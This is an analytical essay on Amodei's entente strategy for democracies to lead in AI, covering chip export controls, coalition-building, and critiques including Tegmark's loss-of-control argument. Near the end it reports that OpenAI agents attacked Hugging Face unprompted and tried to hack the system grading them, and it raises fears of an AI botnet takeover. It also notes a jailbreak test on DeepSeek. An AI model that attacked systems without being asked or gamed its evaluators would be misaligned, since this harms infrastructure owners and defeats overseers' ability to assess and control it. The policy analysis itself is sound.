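# Amodei's entente strategy: a coalition of democracies with a lead in AI

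## What did Amodei propose, and how is it meant to work?

The entente strategy is a proposal for how democracies should handle the arrival of very capable artificial intelligence (AI). Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, put it forward in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would gain a clear lead in AI, largely by controlling who can buy advanced chips. It would use the lead to outmatch autocracies militarily, and would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that took its side. "Entente", French for an understanding, is best known as the name of the alignment of Britain, France and Russia before the First World War.

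The proposal concerns what Amodei calls powerful AI. *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. It can do anything through a computer that a person working remotely can do, and it can work on its own for days or weeks at a time. The hardware that trained it can also run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and in 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026. The copies matter as much to the strategy as the intelligence, because a government with such a model would in effect have a very large workforce, and the number of chips it owned would determine the size of that workforce.

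*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines superintelligence, a higher bar, as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper's own scheme, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, relies on threats of sabotage. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run models. Export controls are government limits on selling goods abroad, here advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities, which gives a developer who is behind a cheaper way to catch up. A lead is the time, in months, that a rival would need to reach the leader's present capabilities. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot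 stop or correct it.

### The argument of 2024

Most of the 2024 essay is about the good that powerful AI might do in its first five to ten years, from curing diseases to raising incomes in poor countries. The entente strategy appears in the fourth section, on peace and governance, where Amodei is much less confident of a good outcome. He expects more intelligence to improve medicine almost by itself, but sees no strong reason to expect the same for democracy, because human conflict is adversarial and AI can help either side. He also notes that the final triumph of liberal democracy that Francis Fukuyama wrote about in the 1990s has not happened, that free trade did not liberalise China, and that the internet may favour authoritarian rule.

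If anything, Amodei thinks AI favours autocrats, because it should make propaganda and surveillance, which they depend on, much more effective. He therefore argues that democracies need to have the upper hand when powerful AI arrives and to set the terms on which it enters the world. This is meant to keep authoritarian states from overpowering democracies and to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian states. Rough parity might be enough for self-defence, but changing how another government treats its own citizens takes leverage, which under this strategy comes from being ahead in AI.

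The strategy begins with the coalition securing its own supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. Chips are a natural place to apply pressure because a country needs them both to train a powerful model and to run millions of copies of it.

The coalition then uses its lead in two ways, which Amodei calls the stick and the carrot. The stick is military superiority achieved with AI. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support for the coalition's strategy to promote democracy. As more countries accept, the worst adversaries become isolated. Eventually these adversaries face the same bargain as everyone else. If they give up competing with the democracies, they receive all the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger opponent. Amodei hopes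 that by then they will be better off accepting.

The argument is weakest at this last step. An autocracy that expects to catch up in two years has good reason to refuse and wait, so the bargain works only if its leaders believe that the gap will last. Amodei allows that the lead may be temporary and says that democracies "may be able to parlay" it into a durable advantage, but he does not explain how. One obvious way would be to use AI to design better AI, so that whoever is ahead pulls further ahead. In a footnote, he says this will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, because factors other than intelligence, such as the speed of physical experiments, will come to limit what smarter AI can do.

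Amodei compares the carrot to "Atoms for Peace", the initiative that President Dwight Eisenhower announced at the United Nations in December 1953. As Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, the United States offered other countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology if they agreed to forgo military uses. A new body, the International Atomic Energy Agency, provided both the help and the monitoring. They conclude that the initiative had notable successes and notable failures.

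The analogy with Eisenhower's offer is loose. Countries that accepted that offer gave up something specific, which inspectors could check, whereas countries that joined the entente would promise to support a strategy for promoting democracy. That promise is much harder to verify, and Amodei names no body that would verify it. The Soviet Union also ran a similar initiative in the 1950s, so the United States was not the only country with something to offer. Amodei's incentive is strongest if nobody outside the coalition can match it, which again depends on the size of the coalition's lead.

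If everything worked, the result could be what Amodei calls an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union broke up that year, leaving the United States and its allies without a serious rival, and the hope is to make such a position last. Amodei also expects this outcome to favour democracy within countries. Governments with the best AI could provide channels of information that autocracies cannot technically block. Dissidents could carry in their pockets an AI adviser more skilled than Srđa Popović, who helped topple the Milošević government in Serbia. This is somewhat awkward, because autocrats would surely notice that the coalition was asking them to accept a bargain for their own good while giving their citizens better tools to remove them.

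Amodei calls the strategy his "current guess" and says that it would be very difficult. It would take close cooperation between AI companies and governments, he says, and "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between carrot and stick. He does not discuss in that section what happens if a coalition that is scaling quickly cannot control its own AI.

### Where the idea came from

Amodei did not present the strategy as wholly his own. In a footnote he writes that "entente strategy" is the title of a forthcoming paper from RAND, the American policy research organisation, which lays out roughly what he describes. More than two years later, RAND does not appear to have published anything under that title. Max Tegmark, a physicist and a critic of the strategy, writes in *The Hopium Wars* that both Amodei and RAND call it the "entente", but he may have been relying on the footnote, so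 this is weak confirmation. RAND did publish Mazarr and Agachi (2025), *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which offers six archetypal strategies as an aid to American planning rather than arguing for one.

The general idea predates Amodei's essay. Three months earlier, O'Keefe (2024) argued in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies could lead in AI and use that position to advance global security and prosperity. Like Amodei, he took Eisenhower's speech as his model.

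The most detailed related argument is *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, which the Hoover Institution at Stanford published in December 2024, two months after Amodei's essay. Its authors are Philip Zelikow, a historian and former diplomat; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Jason Matheny, the president of RAND. There is no good evidence that this is the missing paper, despite Matheny's involvement. Zelikow and colleagues do not use the word "entente", and the RAND draft they cite has a different title and a different subject, joint projects between the government and AI laboratories.

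They worry about strategic surprise, in which an enemy does something with AI that the United States and its friends had not foreseen and could not counter. They want a coalition because no single country has everything needed to prevent this. The talent comes from many countries, and the hardware supply chain outside China runs mainly through the United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel. They have little faith in universal treaties as an alternative, and point out that American and Soviet negotiators took eighteen years to reach their first nuclear agreement.

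Zelikow and colleagues propose circles of cooperation. In the smallest, a few governments would do secret and sometimes dangerous work together to find out what the worst actors could do with the most advanced models and to develop countermeasures. This core would grow out of the partnership between the British and American AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that test frontier models. A larger circle would include a suppliers' group, which is feasible because the supply chain has choke points. Cooperation beyond that would cover scientific exchange and wide access to AI's benefits.

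Like Amodei, they want to secure a democratic advantage at the frontier and see the supply chain as a source of influence, but their document is much more cautious. They would let China into the suppliers' group if it set up its own safety institute. They take no position on how soon AI will reach the upper limits of human ability, and they think it is too early to decide whether governments should push for it. They discuss trading AI benefits for safeguards, which is close to Amodei's carrot, but decline to endorse it yet. They also call it "premature and unwise" to lean on nuclear analogies that divide the world into haves and have-nots. Unlike Amodei, they don't propose using military superiority as a stick or isolating adversaries until they accept terms.

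### What Amodei changed in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei returns to the subject with a focus on risk. He still wants democracies to be ahead, but he no longer treats them as safe holders of powerful AI. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among the actors who might use AI to seize or entrench power, and democracies with strong AI second. AI companies are fourth, which he admits is awkward for him to say. He worries about democracies because repression has always needed many people willing to carry out orders, and some of them refuse. AI tools need very few people, so a democratic government could use them to get around the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own population.

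Amodei argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out mass surveillance at home and mass propaganda entirely. Fully autonomous weapons and AI for strategic decision-making are harder cases, because democracies have legitimate uses for both. For these he asks for great caution and for oversight, perhaps by courts or legislatures, so that a handful of people cannot run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

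In 2024 Amodei valued the lead as a source of leverage, and the January essay also treats it as time that democracies can use to build AI safely. He concedes that taking this time is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of authoritarian states. His solution is to deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment, which would slow them for a few years and let democracies build powerful AI more carefully while still winning comfortably. He proposes only a slight moderation of the pace. He calls stopping, or even slowing substantially, untenable because authoritarian countries would simply keep going. (He wrote this eight months before his September 2026 call to slow down.) He does not think chip denial can work for more than a few years, since China will eventually make its own chips, but he expects the critical period for building powerful AI to fall within those years. He notes that Anthropic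 has lobbied hard for such controls.

He had also changed his mind, or at least his emphasis, about AI that builds better AI. He played down this effect in 2024, but now worries that the leader may pull away because each generation of AI can help design the next, and he argues that an authoritarian country must not be the first to reach that loop. This partly fills a gap in his original argument by showing how a temporary lead could become a lasting one. It also makes coming second much worse. A balance of power would not satisfy him either. If several blocs each had powerful AI and none could defeat the others, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI with which to resist.

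By June 2026 the strategy had become something closer to a programme for an alliance. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, drops the word "entente" from his section on geopolitics and gives the coalition six tasks:

- Manage the supply chain. Members share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and work together to deny them to adversaries.
- Coordinate on AI's risks, with compatible safety standards for companies and joint police and intelligence work against misuse.
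- Share AI's benefits, for example by harmonising medical approvals so that new drugs get through testing faster.
- Defend one another, with enough cyberdefences, drones, secure compute and shared intelligence for the whole coalition.
- Reject AI-powered repression, and adopt safeguards against it at home.
- Cooperate on economic policy if AI costs many people their jobs, since employment crises can spread across borders.

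The first, third and fourth match the supply chain, the carrot and the stick from the 2024 proposal. The others are new and carry over policies that Amodei recommends for the United States in the same essay. The safety standards would follow his proposal that qualified third parties test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could then block a release. The safeguards against repression would resemble his proposals to ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and to stop agencies from buying citizens' data in bulk.

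The terms of entry also changed. In 2024 a country would receive a share of the benefits in return for supporting the promotion of democracy. In June 2026 Amodei proposed starting with like-minded democracies and then admitting countries that are "less naturally aligned" but prepared to meet the coalition's standards. Every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. Read literally, this would admit a government that holds no free elections, provided that it gave up AI-powered repression and accepted the safeguards. Amodei does not say who would judge whether it had done so. The question matters because in January he had advised caution about placing very large data centres in countries with a weak rule of law, where the government could seize them. A coalition whose members share chips freely would need entry standards strict enough to address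 that risk.

In June he was more specific about the military advantage a lead would give. He suggested that a country with a hundred million AI "geniuses" could assign, for example, ten million to military strategy, ten million to making drones and ten million to weapons research. A country with powerful AI fighting one three years behind, he wrote, could be like Second World War Marines fighting medieval swordsmen. The comparison is an illustration, and he gave no calculation for the three years. He had also written in January that denying chips could produce a gap of a few years at most.

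## Can democracies gain such a lead and act as a coalition?

For Amodei's bargain to work, the lead must be large enough that an autocracy cannot wait for it to disappear, and a group of countries must work together to keep it. In late 2026 the United States was months ahead of China. It had also formed partnerships on the AI supply chain, though on quite different terms from those Amodei proposed.

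### How large is the lead?

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest case that democracies can pull further ahead. The company believes that American frontier models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, though it calls such estimates uncertain. It thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they act soon. The paper describes two versions of 2028, one in which they act and one in which they don't.

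The first scenario is essentially the 2024 argument with dates added. Policymakers tighten chip controls, disrupt distillation and speed up the use of AI in democracies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing, so China cannot match a model released that year until 2029 or 2030. Every lab at the frontier is American. The lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, the larger coalition strengthens the lead, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing.

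In the second scenario, policymakers leave the loopholes open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China makes better use of them in its economy and its armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres offer cheaper models around the world, especially in poorer countries. The gap in model intelligence is about the same as it was in May 2026, so Anthropic's bad outcome is roughly what happens if that gap doesn't change.

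Independent estimates also put the gap in months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, reported in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, were still some months behind. These comparisons use released models, so they may understate the lead. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). But a government gains little leverage from these models if their developers are afraid to use them.

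It is also unclear how much a lead of this size would help. In *The Race to What?*, Stefan Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead is in, how big it is and how long it lasts. He accepts that democracies need enough strength to defend themselves, but doubts that a marginal advantage in models would bring military domination, because manufacturing, energy, minerals and logistics also matter. Anthropic partly agrees, since it thinks China could make up for weaker models by adopting them faster and selling them more widely. Amodei's picture of overwhelming force, the Marines against the swordsmen, assumed a three-year gap, which is longer than the best case in Anthropic's paper.

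### Can chip controls enlarge it?

Anthropic's optimism comes from the gap in compute, which is much wider than the gap in models. It cites an analysis of company roadmaps in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, produces 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% as much in 2027. It also cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if restrictions on Chinese access to American compute were stronger.

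The Huawei figures appear to come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which Chris McGuire wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. Anthropic's text attributes the other figure only to "one study". The 4% figure compares the output of two companies and leaves out both the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves and the American chips that Chinese labs smuggle or rent. The 11-fold advantage is closer to a target than a measurement, because it depends on policies that the United States had not adopted when the paper came out.

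Still, Chinese chipmakers will probably struggle to catch up soon. They lack the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and they cannot make enough of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Chinese executives themselves complain about the shortage. One, at a large cloud company, described the effect of access to controlled American chips as "huge, really huge".

Why, then, are Chinese models so close? Anthropic credits Chinese labs with world-class talent, but it blames three leaks for most of the rest:

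- Smuggling. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.
- Overseas data centres. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on controlled chips in Southeast Asia. This was legal, because American export law covered the sale of chips and not remote access to them.
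- Distillation. Chinese labs open thousands of fraudulent accounts with American AI companies and collect the models' outputs to train their own.

Its policy recommendations follow from this list. It calls for tighter rules and bigger enforcement budgets for chips, overseas data centres and chipmaking equipment. It also calls for Congress to make clear that distillation attacks are illegal and to make it easier for American labs to share information about them, and it recommends that the government keep promoting exports of American AI. These measures would help Anthropic commercially, since Chinese labs are its competitors. That is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

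A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule targets the second leak, remote access to chips. Moonshot, the Chinese lab that makes the Kimi models, expected the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it lost this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (November 2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

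If Moonshot developed models at half its present speed, it would need twelve months, the low end of Anthropic's range, to close a gap that it could now close in six. But release dates are only a rough guide to speed, and the halving is one company's expectation, reported second-hand, of the effect of losing access completely. The loss may not be complete, because the rule requires licences, which the government may grant.

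### What if algorithms matter more than chips?

Some awkward evidence comes from Anthropic itself. In May the company wrote that most gains in AI capabilities had historically come from using more compute. In December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had been the main source of capability growth in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, which was less than outsiders had generally guessed.

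That is not a very large amount of computing. About 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips could do it in 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. At perhaps $40,000 a chip, the servers in the Supermicro case would have held about 60,000 chips. On these rough numbers, one successful smuggling operation could supply enough hardware to train a model of this size, if the smugglers' customer could train it as efficiently as Anthropic does.

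The strongest models may well have needed more. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, and Anthropic's largest ones could be exceptions, as Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a discussion on the forum LessWrong that began with *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). backslashN worried that monitoring large stocks of chips becomes less useful if smaller stocks are enough to build dangerous models. The same worry applies to export controls.

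In May, Anthropic had already described algorithmic improvements as "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it", because researchers find them by running many experiments, which require chips. AI models that do research also run on chips, which strengthens the point. Kaplan does not contradict this, and still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two accounts are consistent if a lab uses a modest share of its chips for any one training run and many for the research behind it.

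Unlike a chip, an algorithm can be copied. A rival may get a better training method from a published paper, a departing employee or a spy, without repeating the experiments behind it. How many months of lead a chip advantage provides therefore depends on how fast algorithms improve and how quickly the improvements spread.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a lab with one eleventh of the leader's compute could repeat the leader's training run after about 16 months, if it learned of every improvement. This is within Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, which makes the range look reasonable. But if algorithms improved 30-fold a year, the same chip advantage would give a lead of less than nine months. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks progress may speed up as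 AI does more of the research into algorithms, even without much larger training runs, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A shorter lead would not necessarily matter less, because each month would contain more progress.

Restricting a rival's access to chips is still the best available way to limit how many copies of a model it can run. Chip restrictions are less reliable for preventing the rival from building a comparable model, and protecting algorithms from theft probably matters more than Amodei's chip-centred version of the strategy suggests.

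### Does the coalition exist?

The nearest thing to Amodei's coalition is Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and software. The *Pax Silica Declaration* opens with a commitment to prosperity, technological progress and economic security. Christopher Cytera, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Israel, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and Australia among the founding signatories. But IANS (2026), in *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains*, reports that the Netherlands signed in June 2026, along with Germany and Argentina, and counts more than 20 supporters in total.

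A smaller group went further in November by signing the San Francisco Declaration, a pact on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. Ten countries signed: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Cody Combs (2026) lists them in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, and Deccan Chronicle also reports ten signatories in *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026).

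The list of signatories omits Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Netherlands, home to ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Their governments may cooperate with Washington in other ways, but a pact without them does not by itself control the main choke points in chip production.

Amodei would start with democracies, but the pact's first ten members include the United Arab Emirates and Qatar, monarchies without competitive national elections. Including them makes sense for a supply-chain agreement because they offer money, energy and sites for data centres. No reports suggest that the pact has a condition like Amodei's ban on AI-powered repression.

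The pact's obligations are also light. It creates five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). Cytera had already complained that Pax Silica's entry criteria were unclear and its commitments vague, and that Washington seemed to choose members for their foreign policy rather than their place in the industry. Canada, France, Italy and the European Union were not members when he wrote.

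The American initiative departs from Amodei's plan for shared safety standards. At the June summit Jacob Helberg, the American under secretary in charge, announced a Declaration on AI Opportunity that favours growth over restrictions. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration*, which probably covers the same text, reports nearly three dozen signatories, many more than have joined the November pact.

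American policy on chips weakens the coalition too. Washington decided to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee on the exports, while asking its partners to coordinate their own controls. Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by CEPA, calls this "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." A Dutch or Japanese government that gives up sales to China will notice that the United States is collecting a fee on American ones. The H200 is not Nvidia's newest chip, and one argument for such sales is that they might make China less eager to build its own industry. Anthropic, however, cites a Chinese executive who dismissed the idea that imports would slow the country's drive for self-sufficiency.

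### Would other countries accept its terms?

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a critique for the Toda Peace Institute, Jordan Ryan (2026) objects to the idea of a closed coalition. Ryan argues that an engineered disease or an AI system out of control would not stop at the coalition's borders. Verification has to reach wherever the risks are, including countries the coalition distrusts, and countries are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors were meant for rivals as well as friends. Developing countries, with weak health systems and cyber defences, appear in Amodei's June essay only as recipients of benefits.

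Ryan proposes that the United Nations General Assembly start a process on verifying frontier AI, with the most exposed countries playing a central role in setting standards. Arms-control experts would design checks that work between rivals. A body with wider legitimacy than any one coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. He concedes that this is hard, since talks on verifying the ban on biological weapons collapsed in 2001 after a decade of work, but he sees the difficulty as a reason to start early.

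Amodei has not answered Ryan directly, but he has moved somewhat toward Ryan's position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside each frontier company, that companies in democracies coordinate, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, with close attention to verification. The steps need not happen strictly in that order. The proposal addresses much of Ryan's point about rivals, but almost none of his point about countries without frontier labs. Ryan's objection is weaker on chips, because countries that control the supply chain can restrict exports without anyone else's consent.

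A more immediate worry for allies without frontier labs is dependence on American AI. In Anthropic's good scenario, every frontier lab is in the United States and American AI is the backbone of the world economy. The company also asks the US government to help with "locking in trusted American infrastructure" abroad. This may appeal to Congress, but allied governments such as those of France and South Korea are harder to persuade.

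Events in 2026 gave them reason to worry. In April Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected partners. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, so those without access were at a disadvantage. Michael Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. Allied customers had no say in a decision that presumably cut them off as well.

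Amodei replies to this concern only in general terms, with assurances of sovereignty, shared chips and mutual defence. He does not promise allies access to the best models, or a vote on when to withdraw a model. An ally with all the chips it wanted could still depend on an American company, and on the American government's permission, for the best models to run on them.

### Can the leading democracy be trusted with the lead?

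The strategy would give most of the coalition's power to the United States, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why that is a problem. The company asked the Pentagon for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (October 2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The ruling still stood in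 mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (November 2026).

The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. This argument has some merit, because a private company that can veto an elected government's military decisions is also a danger to democracy. But the uses Anthropic tried to rule out overlap with those Amodei says would make democracies resemble their adversaries, and the leading member of his proposed coalition would not promise to avoid them.

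Amodei answered in June that neither governments nor companies can safely be fully entrusted with AI this capable. Besides the bans on domestic autonomous weapons and bulk data purchases, he suggested giving judges or a legal review panel an "off switch" for autonomous weapons, or training the weapons to respond to legitimate oversight. Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government would have a right to AI as capable as the government's. For companies, he wants regulation and more internal separation of power. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that is supposed to hold the company to its mission.

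These safeguards are sensible, but most of them need the cooperation of the government they would restrain. If the United States gains the lead before adopting them, its allies and its own citizens will have to rely on its restraint in the meantime.

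## Does seeking a lead make a dangerous race worse?

American restraint helps only if Americans can control the AI that puts them ahead. Max Tegmark doubts that anyone could control it. In *The Hopium Wars*, published the same month as Amodei's 2024 essay, he argues that the entente strategy would end in disaster whichever side was leading.

He criticizes the phrase "scaling quickly" in Amodei's description of what the coalition should do. He takes this to mean racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do essentially every cognitive task at least as well as a person. AGI in this sense is close to what Amodei calls powerful AI.

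### Tegmark's "suicide race"

Tegmark argues that if democracies race, China will almost certainly race too, and both sides will cut corners on safety to win. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from what he calls a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively as soon as either one finishes. He thinks the race to AGI is a suicide race because researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it.

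Ten years earlier, he noted, most AI researchers had expected a model like GPT-4 to be decades away, and control had turned out to be harder than many of them expected. Most work on alignment, the attempt to give AI goals that suit human interests, had trained models not to say bad things, which is different from training them not to want bad things. He also expected the first AGI to combine a language model with long-term memory, code compilers and other tools, and thought research on controlling such hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. A company with a working plan would have good reason to share it, he pointed out, because it too would lose if a competitor's AI took over.

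Tegmark concludes that the strategy is against American interests as well as everyone else's, because he expects an AI outside human control to overthrow all governments, including that of the US. Amodei accepts that loss of control could happen, so they disagree mainly about how likely it is.

Tegmark would instead develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals, such as discovering drugs or preventing road deaths. Each country would set binding safety standards for AI, as it already does for medicines and aircraft. The standards would be numerical, like the jet engine failure rate he cites of below 0.0001% per hour. Nobody could sell AGI without a comparable guarantee, and the rules would also cover the development of systems that might escape control.

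Countries would adopt these standards for their own good, so the plan has the advantage of not needing a treaty to get started. Tegmark expects the United States and China to harmonise their standards later and to press other countries to follow. But if either government suspected the other of secretly building AGI, it would have the same reason to race as before.

### Which is worse, loss of control or lasting dictatorship?

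A commenter on *The Hopium Wars* asked how loss of control compares with permanent authoritarian rule. He put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5–25%, and guessed that Amodei considered lasting authoritarianism much more likely, perhaps 50–75% if nobody acted to prevent it. If that guess is right, it would explain how someone who takes loss of control seriously could still favour the entente.

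Another commenter pointed out that the two risks are connected, since a dictator can rule through AI only if humans still control it. Two people might agree that dictatorship is likely if humans keep control of AI, and disagree only about whether humans will keep it.

Whether the entente is a good bet depends partly on how likely humans are to lose control of AI without it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the entente cuts the chance of lasting dictatorship if humans keep control from 60% to 30%, but adds ten percentage points to the chance that they lose control. If the chance of losing control rises from 10% to 20%, the total chance of one disaster or the other falls from 64% to 44%, and the entente looks like a good bet. If it rises from 80% to 90%, the total goes up slightly, from 92% to 93%. Anyone who thinks loss of control is the worse outcome, because it could mean extinction,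 should find the entente less attractive in both cases.

Tegmark replied that this comparison leaves out the option of not building AGI. He said that even someone who feared dictatorship far more than extinction would be crazy to build it without a convincing plan to control it. He argued that both countries could instead develop controllable AI and keep deterring each other as they do now.

Other commenters criticized the idea of tool AI itself. One complained that because Tegmark defines tool AI as controllable, his advice amounted to "build AI safely" without enough detail to act on. Another observed that a harmless assistant could help its user build something dangerous, and Tegmark answered that reasonable standards would ban unrestricted assistants too. The first complaint is fair. Until someone solves the control problem, his standards would effectively ban AGI, and the ban would have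 to work in China as well as in America.

### The case that a lead makes AI safer

In its May 2026 paper, Anthropic argues that a race is dangerous when it is too close. If Chinese labs are level with American labs or just behind them, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments may hesitate to regulate for fear of losing. A large lead would relieve this pressure.

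Anthropic also thinks it matters who leads, because Chinese labs take fewer precautions. As of 2025, only three of the top thirteen Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreaking technique to get around models' safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

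These figures are good evidence that Chinese developers were less careful, but the argument also needs evidence that a closer race makes American developers less careful. That is plausible, but if competition between countries has this effect, competition between American companies presumably does too, and a lead over China doesn't reduce that competition.

### How long would a lead last?

How much time a lead could provide depends on its size and on how much the leader slows down. Suppose the leader is L months ahead and slows to a fraction f of the rival's pace. The rival then closes 1 − f months of the gap each month and catches up after L/(1 − f) months.

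| Lead | Leader's pace, as a share of the rival's | Rival draws level after | Extra time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | one half | 24 months | 12 months |
| 12 months | three quarters | 48 months | 12 months |
| 6 months | one half | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | three quarters | 24 months | 6 months |

The last column shows the delay compared with moving at the rival's pace. At half that pace, a leader takes 24 months to do work that would otherwise have taken 12, and so gains 12 months for safety research. Slowing more gently makes the lead last longer, but the extra time always equals the original lead.

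The entente strategy has a problem that Amodei's 2024 essay does not address. The coalition's lead gives it leverage, but each month it slows down for safety uses up a month of that lead. If it uses the whole lead this way, the autocracy catches up and the coalition has nothing left to bargain with.

The formula also assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's. Distillation, where a rival trains its models on the outputs of the leader's models, makes this false. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic believed Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap this way. When the leader slows, such a rival has less to copy, so the lead might last longer than the formula predicts. But a spy who stole the model itself could end the lead overnight.

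Chip controls could change the result too. If they cut the rival's pace by a quarter, a leader six months ahead could drop to half the rival's original pace and stay in front for 24 months instead of 12. A six-month lead would then give it an extra year. This is the best argument for combining a slowdown with chip controls.

The illustration also assumes that the leader slows down. A country holds the lead, but its companies decide how fast to develop AI, and none of them wants to slow down first. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that the labs were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to back an international framework that could slow development.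 Fortune (2026) reported that the labs wanted government-backed rules that would bind every company at the same time, with verification that each was complying.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei took up the petition's phrase in the essay he published on 12 September 2026. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) reproduces a post in which Coxon said that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

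Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The agents also tried to hack the system grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

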